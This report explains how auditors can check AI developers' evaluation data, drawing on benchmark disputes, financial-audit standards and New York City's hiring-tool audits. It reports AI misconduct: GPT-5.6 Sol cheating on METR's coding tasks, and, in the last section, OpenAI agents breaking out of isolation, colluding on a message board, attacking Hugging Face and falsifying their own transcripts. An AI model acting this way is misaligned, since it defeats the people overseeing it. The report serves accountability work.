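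The software developer Simon Willison objected that LMArena's first public reply did not address the unpublished scores, the point that interested him most. Publishing them would have shown outsiders how well each company was doing at building useful models in general, as well as how good its best attempt was. By September 2025, LMArena (2025) was recording changes to its method in a public log and had a policy of listing only generally available models.

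### Test material, weak effort and the wrong version

Test questions and their answers are often on the public web, and a developer that collects training data from the web may pick them up without noticing. The model then scores well partly by recalling the answers. Auditors can estimate the effect by using questions that have never been public.

A subtler version occurs with Chatbot Arena, where the developer trains on material that only resembles the test. Companies that serve their own models receive the prompts Arena users send to those models, so entering more variants brings in more prompts. Singh and colleagues raised their own share of the prompts from 5.9 to 19.4 percent by going from one variant to three. They then trained copies of a model on mixtures with different amounts of Arena data. Increasing the Arena data from zero to 70 percent of the mixture raised the model's win rate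 on ArenaHard, a fixed test that imitates the Arena, from 23.5 to 49.9 percent, while its performance on other tasks improved little.

LMArena replied that ArenaHard has only 500 questions and uses a language model as the judge instead of human voters, so the gain may not carry over to the real leaderboard. That is a fair objection to the claim about the Arena, but the experiment is still good evidence that a developer can greatly raise a score on one kind of test without improving the model much elsewhere.

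Weak elicitation is even harder to detect. A reader who sees that a model solved 30 percent of a set of laboratory problems usually can't tell whether the testers gave it one attempt or fifty, whether it could search the literature, or whether anyone tried extra training. The gap between METR's two estimates for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max suggests how much these details may matter.

The best-known dispute over model versions followed the release of Llama 4. Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'* quotes Yann LeCun, then Meta's departing chief AI scientist, who told the *Financial Times* that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. If he is right, each published score may have been accurate for some model, but customers could not use any single model that had earned all of them. LeCun was leaving to found his own company and, according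 to The Decoder, was speaking bluntly about Meta, so he is not a neutral witness. However, the same accusation had surfaced almost immediately after the release.

A developer's safety test results can mislead if the developer tested an early checkpoint, or tested with the safeguard classifier switched on and then described the result as a property of the model.

### Missing conditions and moving thresholds

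System cards could remove much of this uncertainty by stating the conditions of each test. Brundage and colleagues judge that developers rarely publish the precise conditions of an evaluation, or enough detail to tell whether its conclusions generalise. They also judge that outsiders usually cannot tell whether a company softened or withheld negative findings. They argue for more outside auditing, and many of them work for organisations that would carry it out.

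In February 2026, Anthropic published a risk report with a section on the risk that AI systems would automate AI research, which drew on a survey of staff about their use of the company's models. METR (2026) reviewed the report and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion about this risk. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk because of its small sample, its coarse questions and the way Anthropic had framed them. METR's earlier research had also shown that people's answers to such surveys are poorly calibrated, meaning that their estimates differ systematically from the truth. The report's argument also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

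The public could not have made all of these criticisms. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists non-public material that Anthropic supplied, including details of its follow-up with survey participants, an internal review of the report, some results from its monitoring for signs of acceleration, and the survey questions, without which the survey results are hard to interpret. METR had also seen a version of the report with five passages that Anthropic removed before publication.

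Even a complete and accurate score can mislead if the developer changes the threshold after seeing it. Suppose a company's policy calls for stricter safeguards if a model scores 50 percent or higher on a virology test, and a new model scores 54. Staff re-examine the test, notice that many of the questions need only textbook knowledge, and raise the threshold to 60. They may well be right about the questions, but they probably would not have looked so closely if the model had scored 46. Readers of the final system card see only a score of 54 and a threshold of 60, and don't learn that the threshold was raised.

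In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the safety policies of twelve AI companies against 65 criteria taken mainly from risk management in other high-risk industries. The median score was 18 percent and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34 percent. Some companies had weakened commitments in later versions of their policies without a clear justification. Stelling and colleagues argue that without a log of changes and the reasons for them, outsiders cannot easily tell whether a company has adapted its policy to new knowledge or relaxed it.

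Stelling and colleagues also found that every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would tolerate, often because its thresholds relied on words like "severe" or "acceptable". A company with such a threshold can decide after the test what "severe" means, so it never has to change the threshold. They assessed only written commitments, so a company's practice could be better or worse than its score suggests.

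### Anthropic's self-rated research index

In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development its model Claude does. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes the index, along with measures of how well the company oversees its AI agents and how it divides its computing power. The index is a *self-measured figure*, meaning that the developer defines, collects and grades it itself.

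The index uses a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). At AL3, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", it completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises. Anthropic put 26 percent of its research and development work at AL4 in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. More than 90 percent was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

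According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its July 2026 work records, Slack messages and other internal documents, and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude then studied how staff and AI systems carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude grader assigned the levels.

Using a separate grader keeps the model that gathers the evidence from also judging it. But both models are Claude, so they may share the same misconceptions about what Claude contributes. The figure also depends on where the grader draws the line between AL3 and AL4. The grader must decide whether a human "closely directed" or merely "supervised" a piece of work, which seems difficult even for someone who watched it being done. If more than 90 percent of the work is at AL3 or above and 26 percent is at AL4, then about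 64 percent is at AL3. Moving one in ten of those tasks up a level would raise the 26 percent to about 32 percent.

A lenient grader would probably be lenient about February too, so leniency alone can't explain a rise from under 1 percent to 26 percent. But a threshold can exaggerate a steady change, because the share above it jumps when the typical task moves from slightly below the line to slightly above it. The records also favour work that leaves a written trace, so they capture more of what AI agents do than of what researchers work out in conversation.

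It is unclear which way Anthropic would want this number to err. A high figure might impress investors, and ETV Bharat reported in November that the company was preparing for its Wall Street debut. A high figure also supports chief executive Dario Amodei's call for the industry to slow down. But it could embarrass Anthropic, which must argue that its research automation is still under control. An auditor would therefore have to test for both overstatement and understatement.

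Anthropic reported that its monitoring system blocked about one in 47,000 of its agents' decisions in August. That could mean the agents seldom try anything dangerous, or that the monitor misses most of their dangerous attempts. The reported share of research computing power used for safety work, about 6 percent, is based on a single week in July.

Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledged the lack of standard methods and the risk of using AI systems to evaluate AI-generated work. Anthropic also plans to let outside evaluators monitor these measures. The closest thing to an outside check so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but it examines the pace of development, not how much of the work Claude leads. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most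 informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers go faster.

Other companies measure themselves differently. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) covers how much the company's staff use AI agents, how researchers spend their time, and how many lines of code and experiments they produce. Readers can't compare these figures with Anthropic's 26 percent to tell which company has automated more.

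### Results that count against the developer

Developers do publish findings that they might have preferred to leave out. In a report on how people use Claude, Anthropic wrote that the model succeeds less often on tasks that would take a human longer. According to The Decoder, the company then halved its forecast of AI's effect on productivity to account for the failures. OpenAI's November publication also covers areas where its agents perform unevenly.

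An auditor can reasonably trust a developer's unfavourable results more than its favourable ones, because the developer had a motive to hide the unfavourable ones and published them anyway. Courts give weight to statements against the speaker's own interest for the same reason. But a company may concede a small weakness to make the rest of a report more believable, and an admission about productivity gives no information about a virology test that the company ran and left out.

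Developers also often have the only detailed data. Nobody outside Anthropic could have sampled 15,000 of its internal tasks. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that public benchmarks can't reveal how far AI is speeding up AI development, and that the evidence has to come from inside the companies. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which has no product to sell, similarly says that outsiders depend almost fully on "patchy, voluntary releases" from companies for information on the subject. An auditor who discarded every self-measured figure would have very little evidence on this question.

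## Checking a developer's evaluation data for accuracy and completeness

An auditor who needs the developer's figures has to check them before relying on them. Financial auditors have the same problem with a client's ledgers. When they use information the company produced, paragraph .10 of the PCAOB's AS 1105 requires them to test its accuracy and completeness, or the company's controls over them, and to evaluate whether the information is precise and detailed enough for the audit.

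Accuracy and completeness need separate tests. The PCAOB's *Inspection Observations Related to Auditor Use of Data and Reports* (2024) gives the example of a company's list of the equipment it bought during the year. An auditor who checks purchases on the list without first testing whether the list is complete may miss errors or fictitious purchases.

When PCAOB inspectors find a problem in an audit, they send the firm a comment form. In each of the 2021 and 2022 inspection cycles, about 17 percent of the forms described auditors who had not done enough to test the accuracy and completeness of company information and similar reports, or the controls over them. This is a share of forms, not of all audits, so it doesn't show how often auditors fail to do enough testing. In some cases, the firm had drawn its sample from a company list without testing whether the list was complete. An auditor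 of an AI system would make the same mistake by sampling transcripts from a developer's folder without checking whether the folder was complete.

The PCAOB wrote paragraph .10 for company accounts, but it translates fairly easily into steps for evaluation data.

| Step | Fault it can find | Fault it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Get the register of all evaluation runs | Runs that the developer recorded but did not report | Runs that nobody recorded |
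| Look up jobs from the compute records in the register | Runs missing from the register | Runs missing from both |
| Trace reported scores to transcripts and mark a sample again | Miscopied scores, wrong arithmetic, bad marking | Weak prompts |
| Compare the tested version with the deployed one | A score that belongs to a different model | Changes made after the comparison |
| Rerun a sample of the tests | Scores that do not come out a second time | Flaws in the design of the test |
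| Check who could edit or delete records | Opportunities to remove a bad run unnoticed | Whether anyone took them |

### Looking for missing runs

An auditor can pick runs from the register and use their transcripts to check whether they took place. This can't reveal runs missing from the register, just as checking the items on a company's list of debts to suppliers can't reveal unlisted debts. To test completeness, the auditor has to start from a different record, preferably one that other people keep for another purpose, and check whether each item in it appears in the register.

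Compute records are a good starting point. Large models run on specialised chips, which a company has to share among its teams. The program that assigns jobs to chips, called the scheduler, typically logs who started each job, when it ran and how many chips it used. The staff who run the scheduler have no particular stake in the virology scores. Brundage and colleagues include compute allocation among the non-public information that auditors should see. However, the developer keeps both the compute records and the evaluation data, so they are only partly independent. If the developer rents its chips from a cloud provider, the provider's usage records would be better evidence, especially if the provider sends them directly to the auditor.

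Some tests do not appear as separate jobs in the compute records. Staff can send a few hundred questions to a copy of the model that is already running for other purposes. To find such a test, the auditor needs that copy's request logs or a record of who opened the file of test questions. A contractor may run a test on its own account, in which case the work would appear on its invoices. The auditor can also compare totals. If the register accounts for 9,000 chip-hours and the evaluation team's budget shows 14,000, the developer needs to explain the other 5,000.

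Before drawing a sample, the auditor needs to copy the register and settle what counts as a run. Staff could add missing entries to the register if they learned which jobs were in the sample before the auditor copied it. Developers start many jobs that crash, or that run only ten questions to check that the software works, and it is reasonable to leave these out of a system card. But if staff can label a run "debugging" after seeing its score, the auditor cannot rely on the label. A simple rule is that the register must include every job that loads the test questions, and the developer must give a reason for each one it excludes from its results.

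### What 60 matching jobs show

Suppose a developer's compute records show 2,000 evaluation jobs in a year. The auditor draws 60 of them at random and finds all 60 in the register. If a fraction *u* of all the jobs were unregistered, the probability of this result would be about

(1 − *u*)⁶⁰

The 95 percent upper bound is the value of *u* that makes this probability 5 percent:

*u* = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 0.049

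The auditor can therefore be 95 percent confident that no more than about 5 percent of the jobs are missing from the register. When none of the sampled jobs are missing, this upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the sample size.

| Jobs drawn, all found in the register | 95 percent upper bound on unregistered jobs |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5 percent |
| 60 | 4.9 percent |
| 100 | 3.0 percent |
| 300 | 1.0 percent |

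Suppose 100 of the 2,000 runs of a virology test are missing from the developer's records, and the recorded runs average 40 percent with a highest score of 45. If the missing runs are a random selection, for example because a server failed one weekend, including them would change neither figure much. But if they are missing because they all scored 80, including them would raise the average only to 42 and the highest score to 80. For a dangerous capability, the highest score is usually the one that matters.

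A random sample is also unlikely to find a small, deliberate omission. If a developer hid two of the 2,000 jobs, a sample of 60 would include at least one of them only about 6 percent of the time.

Where the records allow it, matching every job by computer is better than sampling. The PCAOB accepts testing the whole population instead of a sample, for example when the auditor can automate the procedure effectively. According to *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board; Notice of Filing of Proposed Rules* (2024), published by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, financial auditors already sometimes use software to test every transaction in an account. If the scheduler and the register use the same job numbers, comparing 2,000 entries takes seconds. The auditor then needs to sample only where somebody has to read the records to decide whether two entries describe the same run.

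If full matching isn't possible, the auditor can check every job that loaded the virology questions and sample the rest. It also makes sense to check jobs that were cancelled partway through and jobs from the last days before the release decision. These hand-picked jobs may not represent the others, but even one hidden run would be an important finding.

If one job in a random sample of 60 is missing, the upper bound rises to about 7.7 percent. The reason it is missing is more informative than the new bound. If the job stopped after two minutes because a chip failed, its absence is a gap in record-keeping, but if it ran to the end and produced a high score, its absence suggests that someone chose to leave it out.

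### Checking the scores

In auditing, recalculation means checking the arithmetic. The auditor averages the individual marks and compares the result with the published figure. This is quick and finds copying errors, but it doesn't show whether the marks themselves are correct. To check that, the auditor or a specialist has to read the transcripts and mark the answers again.

Suppose a model gave 400 answers on a test of dangerous knowledge and an automatic grader accepted 160 of them, a score of 40 percent. The auditor re-marks 50 accepted and 50 rejected answers, chosen at random, and finds that one of the accepted answers is wrong and 4 of the rejected answers are right. If these rates hold for all 400 answers, about 157 of the accepted answers and 19 of the rejected ones are correct, which gives a score of 44 percent with a standard error of about 2.4 points. If the developer's threshold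 for stricter safeguards is 45 percent, the sample is too small to show whether the model reaches it, and the auditor should probably read all 240 rejected answers.

The auditor also has to check that the score came from the right model. The developer can compute digital fingerprints of the parameter file it tested and the one that serves its customers. If the fingerprints are identical, so are the parameters. The settings, the instructions that the developer adds to every conversation, and the safeguard classifier each need a separate comparison. The right version to test depends on the claim. For its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, METR received API access to both the final checkpoint and a "railfree" version, apparently one without some of the safeguards. The final checkpoint would suit a claim about the product, and the railfree version would suit a claim about the model alone.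 API access alone doesn't show which file is running, so the auditor needs the developer's cooperation or direct access to the files.

A rerun seldom gives exactly the same score, so the auditor needs to know how large a difference luck could produce. Suppose the developer reports 30 percent on 200 questions. If the two runs were completely independent, the standard error of the difference between them would be

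√(2 × 0.3 × 0.7 ÷ 200) ≈ 0.046, or 4.6 points.

A gap of 9 points could therefore just about be due to chance. The rerun uses the same questions, and a model tends to get the same easy ones right each time, so the gap should be smaller. If the rerun scores 41, the auditor should look for a cause, such as a different time limit or a prompt improved between runs. Comparing the runs question by question usually helps more than comparing the totals. The auditor should choose which tests to rerun from the full register, including runs the developer never published.

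### A score that depended on the scoring rule

An auditor could complete all these steps, find no errors and still have no usable score, because testers may disagree about what counts as success. METR had this problem when it tried to estimate GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes the test as more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a whole day.

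METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the evaluation environment, or using strategies that the task disallows, to get a better result. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol's intermediate submissions contained exploits that revealed information about a task's hidden tests. In another, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same harness, and its estimate depended on how it scored the cheating attempts.

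| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range that METR's tasks can reliably measure |

A hypothetical example shows why the results differ so much. Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solving three within the rules, failing three and cheating on four. Its success rate is 30 percent if cheating counts as failure, 70 percent if it counts as success, and 50 percent (three of six) if the tester discards those four attempts. The tasks could therefore be longer than the model's time horizon, shorter than it or equal to it. If a model passes most of even the longest tasks in the set, the tester has to estimate its time horizon by extending the trend beyond them.

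All three rules have a defensible purpose. Counting cheating as failure measures what the model accomplishes without cheating, but it may understate what the model could do, because a model that took a shortcut might have been able to solve the task properly. Counting it as success gives the model credit for tasks it may be unable to do. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data for several informative long tasks.

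The rule for scoring cheating also changes how the model compares with its rivals. Transformer notes that under METR's standard rule, GPT-5.6 Sol was roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, both Anthropic models, but that counting the cheating as success raised the estimate more than tenfold. A developer could therefore give very different impressions of its model by reporting only one of these figures, even though each is accurate.

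METR did not consider any of the three numbers robust. It still concluded from other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, and from the long-term trend in AI capabilities, that the model's software and research abilities were not significantly beyond the state of the art. METR therefore relied partly on developer-generated scores, which need the same checks as any others.

An auditor reviewing a score like this should ask which rule the developer used, when it adopted the rule, and what the result would be under the alternatives. Reading some of the attempts that nobody flagged also helps, because undetected cheating counts as success under all three rules. METR thinks the prompts and the exact wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so a rerun with slightly different wording could produce a different score even if the model's abilities were the same.

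The interval of 13 to 11,400 hours is too imprecise to support a conclusion, so it fails the last part of paragraph .10. A score can also be precise but not detailed enough. Suppose a model answers 100 of 500 biology questions correctly, a score of 20 percent with a narrow margin of error. If 50 of the questions concern the most dangerous step and the model got 30 of them right, it scored 60 percent on that step. An auditor who sees only the total can't know this and should ask for the results by topic.

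### Who can change the records

The PCAOB's alternative, testing the controls instead of the data, is attractive when a developer runs thousands of evaluations a month. For digital records, the relevant controls include *information technology general controls*, which apply to whole systems, such as rules on who has administrator rights. They also include *automated application controls*, which are checks built into a program, such as one that prevents an evaluation tool from starting a run until it has created an entry in the register. The SEC's notice describes amendments to AS 1105 that put more emphasis on controls over information technology. The amendments apply to audits of financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2025.

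To test such controls, an auditor could get the list of accounts that can delete transcripts and ask why each needs that power. The auditor could also log in with an ordinary account and try to delete a dummy entry, and look for the approval of each deletion in a sample of real ones. But system administrators can often delete both an entry and the record of its deletion, so it seems wise to test the records directly for the few results on which a release decision depends, however good the controls look.

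A developer might also tell the auditor that a safety committee reviews every result before release. According to the PCAOB's staff, the effectiveness of a control that uses computer-generated reports depends partly on the controls over those reports. If the committee works from a dashboard, the auditor has to find out how scores get onto the dashboard and who can leave one off.

These checks depend on at least one set of records being genuine. A company that forged its compute records to match its register would pass the matching test, and an outsider would struggle to notice. Brundage and colleagues propose four assurance levels for AI audits, and only at the highest could an auditor rule out significant deception by the company. They do not think the top two levels are feasible yet.

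### Hiring tools in New York City

New York City has required bias audits of hiring and promotion software since 2023, and the history of these audits shows how reliable an audit is when nobody checks the data. The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021, Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2021) allows an employer to screen candidates with such software only if an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results.

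For a tool that selects candidates, the auditor calculates the *selection rate*, the share of applicants selected, for each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two. A group's *impact ratio* is its selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate. The law sets no minimum ratio, but US federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule.

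The city's rule bars auditors who work for the employer or the vendor, or who have a financial interest in either. But in the rule's example, the vendor collects applicant data from several employers and gives it to the auditor, so the data does not come from an independent source. The minimum audit consists of calculations, and none of the listed steps involves comparing the supplied data with another record.

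Even simple recalculation would have revealed an error in the city's example. The table shows the tool selecting 204 of 408 Hispanic or Latino applicants, or 50 percent. The breakdown by sex shows it selecting 90 of 205 Hispanic men and 82 of 190 Hispanic women, or about 44 and 43 percent. The breakdown has 13 fewer applicants, perhaps because it leaves out people whose sex was unknown, but 13 people can't account for 32 more selections. Using the breakdown's figures, the group's impact ratio would be about 0.84 instead of the 0.97 in the table. The data is invented and the error harmed nobody, but it remained in the final rule.

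Real audits under the law have similar problems. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024, 116 audits in 44 reports. Two of the six researchers work for the American Civil Liberties Union, a civil rights advocacy group. In some reports, the selection rate did not match the numbers of applicants and selections in the same table. Three quarters of the reports used historical data from employers' use of the tools, and 16 percent used test data, which the rules allow when there isn't enough historical data. One audit that used test data generated the applicants' scores with a random-number function, so its results had nothing to do with the hiring tool.

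The most common gap was missing information about applicants. In 83 percent of the audits, the sex or race of some applicants was unknown. The rules require auditors to state how many people they left out for this reason, but not to estimate the effect. Gerchick and colleagues calculated the possible range for each group by assuming that all the unknown applicants belonged to it. If a group has *a* applicants, of whom the tool selected *s*, and *x* applicants are unknown, its true selection rate lies between

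*s* ÷ (*a* + *x*) and (*s* + *x*) ÷ (*a* + *x*).

In the city's example, the tool selected 170 of 390 Black applicants, an impact ratio of 0.84. The calculations leave out 250 people of unknown sex or race. If all 250 were Black, the ratio could be anywhere from 0.51, if the tool rejected them all, to 1.27, if it selected them all.

Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge that these assumptions are extreme. Under them, 70 percent of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8 in the real audits that disclosed the number of unknown applicants. The figure fell to 28 percent when the researchers assumed that the unknown applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as the known ones, so the missing records could still reverse many results.

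The data may also come from other employers. Employers that use the same tool can pool their data, and an employer can sometimes rely on an audit that includes little or none of its own data. Since employers set different cut-off scores, a tool may have a different effect at each company. Gerchick and colleagues often couldn't tell how much of an audit's data came from the employer that published the audit.

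It is also unclear how many audits should exist. Gerchick and colleagues found audits for only about 2 percent of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue, although an industry report found that more than 98 percent of them use software to track applicants. Many of these programs may fall outside the law, and employers have wide discretion to decide whether it covers theirs, so a missing audit doesn't prove a violation.

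The city's own checks were weak. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies in the state, published a review of how the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the department found one problem in 32 published audits, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same 32. The department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office, and the Comptroller called its enforcement "ineffective".

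Rereading published audits would not identify employers who had published nothing. According to the Comptroller's newsletter, which 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reposted, the department had trouble identifying violations, particularly when employers did not disclose their use of AI or post an audit. Unregistered runs are hard to find in the register for the same reason. Complaints from job applicants could have been an independent source of evidence, although many applicants don't know that software is screening them. But when the Comptroller's staff made test calls about AI hiring tools to the city's 311 hotline, 75 percent of the calls never reached the department.

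DLA Piper, a law firm, reports that the department has agreed to most of the recommendations, including interviews with employers and demonstrations of the tools where appropriate. Demonstrations could be a real improvement if inspectors choose the inputs. Cen and Alur point out that an auditor must at least be able to query a hiring tool to create test data for it, which an auditor working only from the vendor's historical records can't do.

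The city has a similar problem with its own software, because it relies on its agencies to report which AI tools they use, according to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026). A city spokesman said the city's annual report in March documented a record number of algorithmic tools. That could mean that agencies are using more tools, or that they are reporting more of the ones they already had.

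## Logs and staff statements that only the developer can supply

An auditor who doubts a virology score can rerun the test, but nobody can repeat a model's original training or the work employees gave it before release. For these, the auditor has only what the developer recorded at the time and what its staff remember.

Some important claims depend almost entirely on logs and staff statements. A developer might claim that it has carried out no undisclosed training runs, that its monitors cover every copy of its models in use, and that a security incident happened as its report describes. An auditor can't test these claims by querying the model. The auditor needs the ledger of computing jobs, the monitors' records and the transcripts of the incident, all of which the developer keeps. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to see governance records and interview staff, to a degree that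 depends on how much assurance the audit is meant to give.

For each kind of record, the auditor can look for somebody else whose own records would disagree if it were false.

| Record | Who could falsify it | What would contradict it | How an auditor can corroborate it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent transcripts | Staff who run the logging system, and sometimes the agent | Traces on the systems the agent used | Pick actions that left a trace elsewhere and look for them in the transcripts |
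| Monitoring alerts | Staff who set the monitor's rules or close its alerts | Harmful activity with no alert | Set off a harmless test alert; follow past alerts to the staff's response |
| Incident reports | The staff, managers and lawyers who write them | The victim's account | Get the victim's records directly |
| Compute ledgers | Administrators of the scheduler | Cloud invoices, electricity use | Compare the total with what the chips could have done |
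| Decision records | Whoever writes or edits the minutes | Messages and files from the same days | Check the version history against the dates of the evidence discussed |
| Interviews | The person answering, or a manager who coached them | A colleague's answer, or a document | Interview people separately and check details that leave a trace |
| Written representations | The person signing | Any of the records above | Have the person best placed to know sign it |

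To test the claim about monitors, the auditor would start from a list of running models kept by someone other than the monitoring team. If the scheduler shows 400 running copies and the monitor receives data from 388, the developer has to explain the other 12. A test alert shows only that the monitor works today, so to check last month, the auditor can compare how long each copy ran with how long it sent data to the monitor. A copy that ran for 30 days and sent data for 22 was unmonitored for 8 days.

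Decision records are easy to write after the event. If a safety committee's minutes record a review of a model's biology scores on 3 May, but the score file dates from 5 May, either somebody wrote the minutes later or the committee reviewed something else. An auditor who reads only the minutes would miss the discrepancy.

### Tamper-evident logs

A developer can make its records harder to alter unnoticed with a *tamper-evident log*, in which each entry carries a fingerprint of the one before it. The fingerprint comes from a hash function, which turns a text of any length into a short value called a hash. The same text always gives the same hash, and with a good function, such as the widely used SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to find a second text with the same hash. The log works as follows:

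1. The logging system combines the first entry with a fixed starting value and computes the hash.
2. For each later entry, it joins the previous hash to the new text and hashes them together: *h*ₙ = H(*h*ₙ₋₁ ‖ *e*ₙ), where *e*ₙ is the new entry, H is the hash function and ‖ means "joined to".
3. At regular intervals, the developer sends the latest hash to an outsider, such as the auditor, who keeps it.
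4. When the auditor later receives the full log, the auditor recomputes every hash and compares the result with the one on file.

A toy example shows why an edit to the log is visible. Suppose the log lists the chip-hours (one chip running for one hour) that each of four jobs used. Each job's hash is the remainder after multiplying the previous hash by 7, adding the job's chip-hours and dividing by 97. The first job uses 0 as the previous hash.

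| Job | Chip-hours | Original hash | Hash if someone changes job 2 to 30 | Hash without job 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | 23 | 23 | 23 |
| 2 | 300 | 73 | 94 | none |
| 3 | 80 | 9 | 59 | 47 |
| 4 | 250 | 22 | 81 | 94 |

Changing job 2 alters every hash after it, so an auditor who has the original final hash, 22, can tell that a log ending in 81 is not the original. The toy rule is easy to cheat, because changing 300 to 397 leaves every hash the same, but SHA-256 has no known weakness of this kind.

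A hash-chained log needs a copy of its hashes held outside the developer's control. Without one, an administrator who controls the whole log can edit an entry and recompute all the later hashes, and the altered chain will look consistent. Even with outside copies, a developer that sends a hash each night can rewrite that day's entries undetected before sending it.

The last column shows what the method can't detect. If job 2 never entered the log, the developer sends the auditor 94 at the start, and the auditor later computes 94 too. The auditor would notice if somebody deleted job 2 after sending 22, because the recomputed log would end in 94. Numbering the entries doesn't reveal a job that was never logged, because the system numbers only what it receives. The method also can't detect an entry that was false when it was logged.

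### Accounting for compute

A job missing from the log still used chips, so the auditor can compare the logged computing with the total the developer's chips could have done. Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips, which could supply 100,000 × 24 × 90 = 216 million chip-hours over 90 days. The log lists jobs that used 190 million, and maintenance records show chips idle or under repair for another 14 million. That leaves 12 million chip-hours, or 5.6 percent of the total, unexplained. A training run on 5,000 chips for 30 days uses 3.6 million, so three unlogged runs of that size could fit in the gap.

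Electricity records can help check the developer's ledger of chip use, since chips listed as idle should not be drawing full power. They are less useful if the developer lists a secret training run as something else, such as answering customers' questions. The auditor would then have to inspect the largest jobs to see whether they saved model checkpoints, which a service for customers has no reason to do. The developer might also rent chips that appear nowhere in the ledger, though the payments should probably appear in its accounts.

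Compute accounting works only for large runs. Fine-tuning on 64 chips for a day takes 1,536 chip-hours, less than 0.001% of the total. Compute records therefore could not support OpenAI's assertion to METR that nobody had artificially suppressed the relevant capabilities of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, since a small amount of extra training might be enough to suppress them.

A ledger records that a training run took place, but not what the model learned in it. Apollo Research proposes that outsiders review the sensitive records of training runs and publish only their conclusion, which would support the developer's claims without revealing its methods. It concedes that developers know far more about their own runs than outsiders feasibly could, but argues that detecting scheming requires different skills, which an outside group could build by working with several developers.

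### METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack

The best public example of outsiders working from a company's logs followed the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI's agents were taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym, in which an agent proves it has broken into a program by retrieving hidden data. Some tasks were impossible to solve in the intended way. Agents that were supposed to be isolated found one another, improvised a message board and broke into Hugging Face's systems.

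Only OpenAI held the record of the agents' reasoning. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, publicly asked OpenAI to release the agents' traces (Ticong, 2026, *Hugging Face CEO Asks OpenAI for Agent Traces, $100M Compute*). The newsletter Platformer notes that OpenAI gave outside researchers access voluntarily.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work on site at OpenAI. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They had planned one two-day visit, but OpenAI invited them back twice, and the evidence changed considerably between visits.

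| Visit | Transcripts available | Share of the agents' activity covered |
|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80, later about 280, which OpenAI had selected | Unknown at the time |
| 5–6 August | The same set | About 30 percent, by OpenAI's later estimate |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | A little over 90 percent |

OpenAI had chosen the early transcripts by searching for signs of particular steps in the intrusion. To find out what was missing, the researchers took a random sample of 100 messages from the message board and looked for the agents that had written them. This is the same method as sampling jobs from compute records and looking for them in the register of evaluation runs. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the researchers found the agents behind only three of them. OpenAI's more detailed search found six.

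For the third visit, OpenAI supplied every ExploitGym transcript from the main week that mentioned the board. The researchers sampled another 100 messages. They found the exact action behind 93, identified a likely or certain author for 6 more, and could not trace one. They concluded that the agents in their dataset were responsible for "well over 95%" of the relevant activity on the board. This estimate is reasonable but slightly stronger than the sample alone can prove, because one untraced message in 100 is compatible with up to about 4.7 percent of messages coming from agents outside the dataset.

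The test would also miss any agent that attacked Hugging Face without using the message board, because both the sample and the search for transcripts started from the board. The count of about 700 attackers, out of about 1,200 agents that used the board, therefore includes only board users.

The researchers learned only on the third visit that some agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts. The agents believed that an automated scorer would read the transcripts to check how they had obtained the hidden data. In at least 96 transcripts, about 7 percent, an agent had made a command appear to return something it had not returned. The researchers found only small, obvious tests but could not rule out subtler cases. A tamper-evident log would not have revealed the falsification, because the output was already false when the logging system received it.

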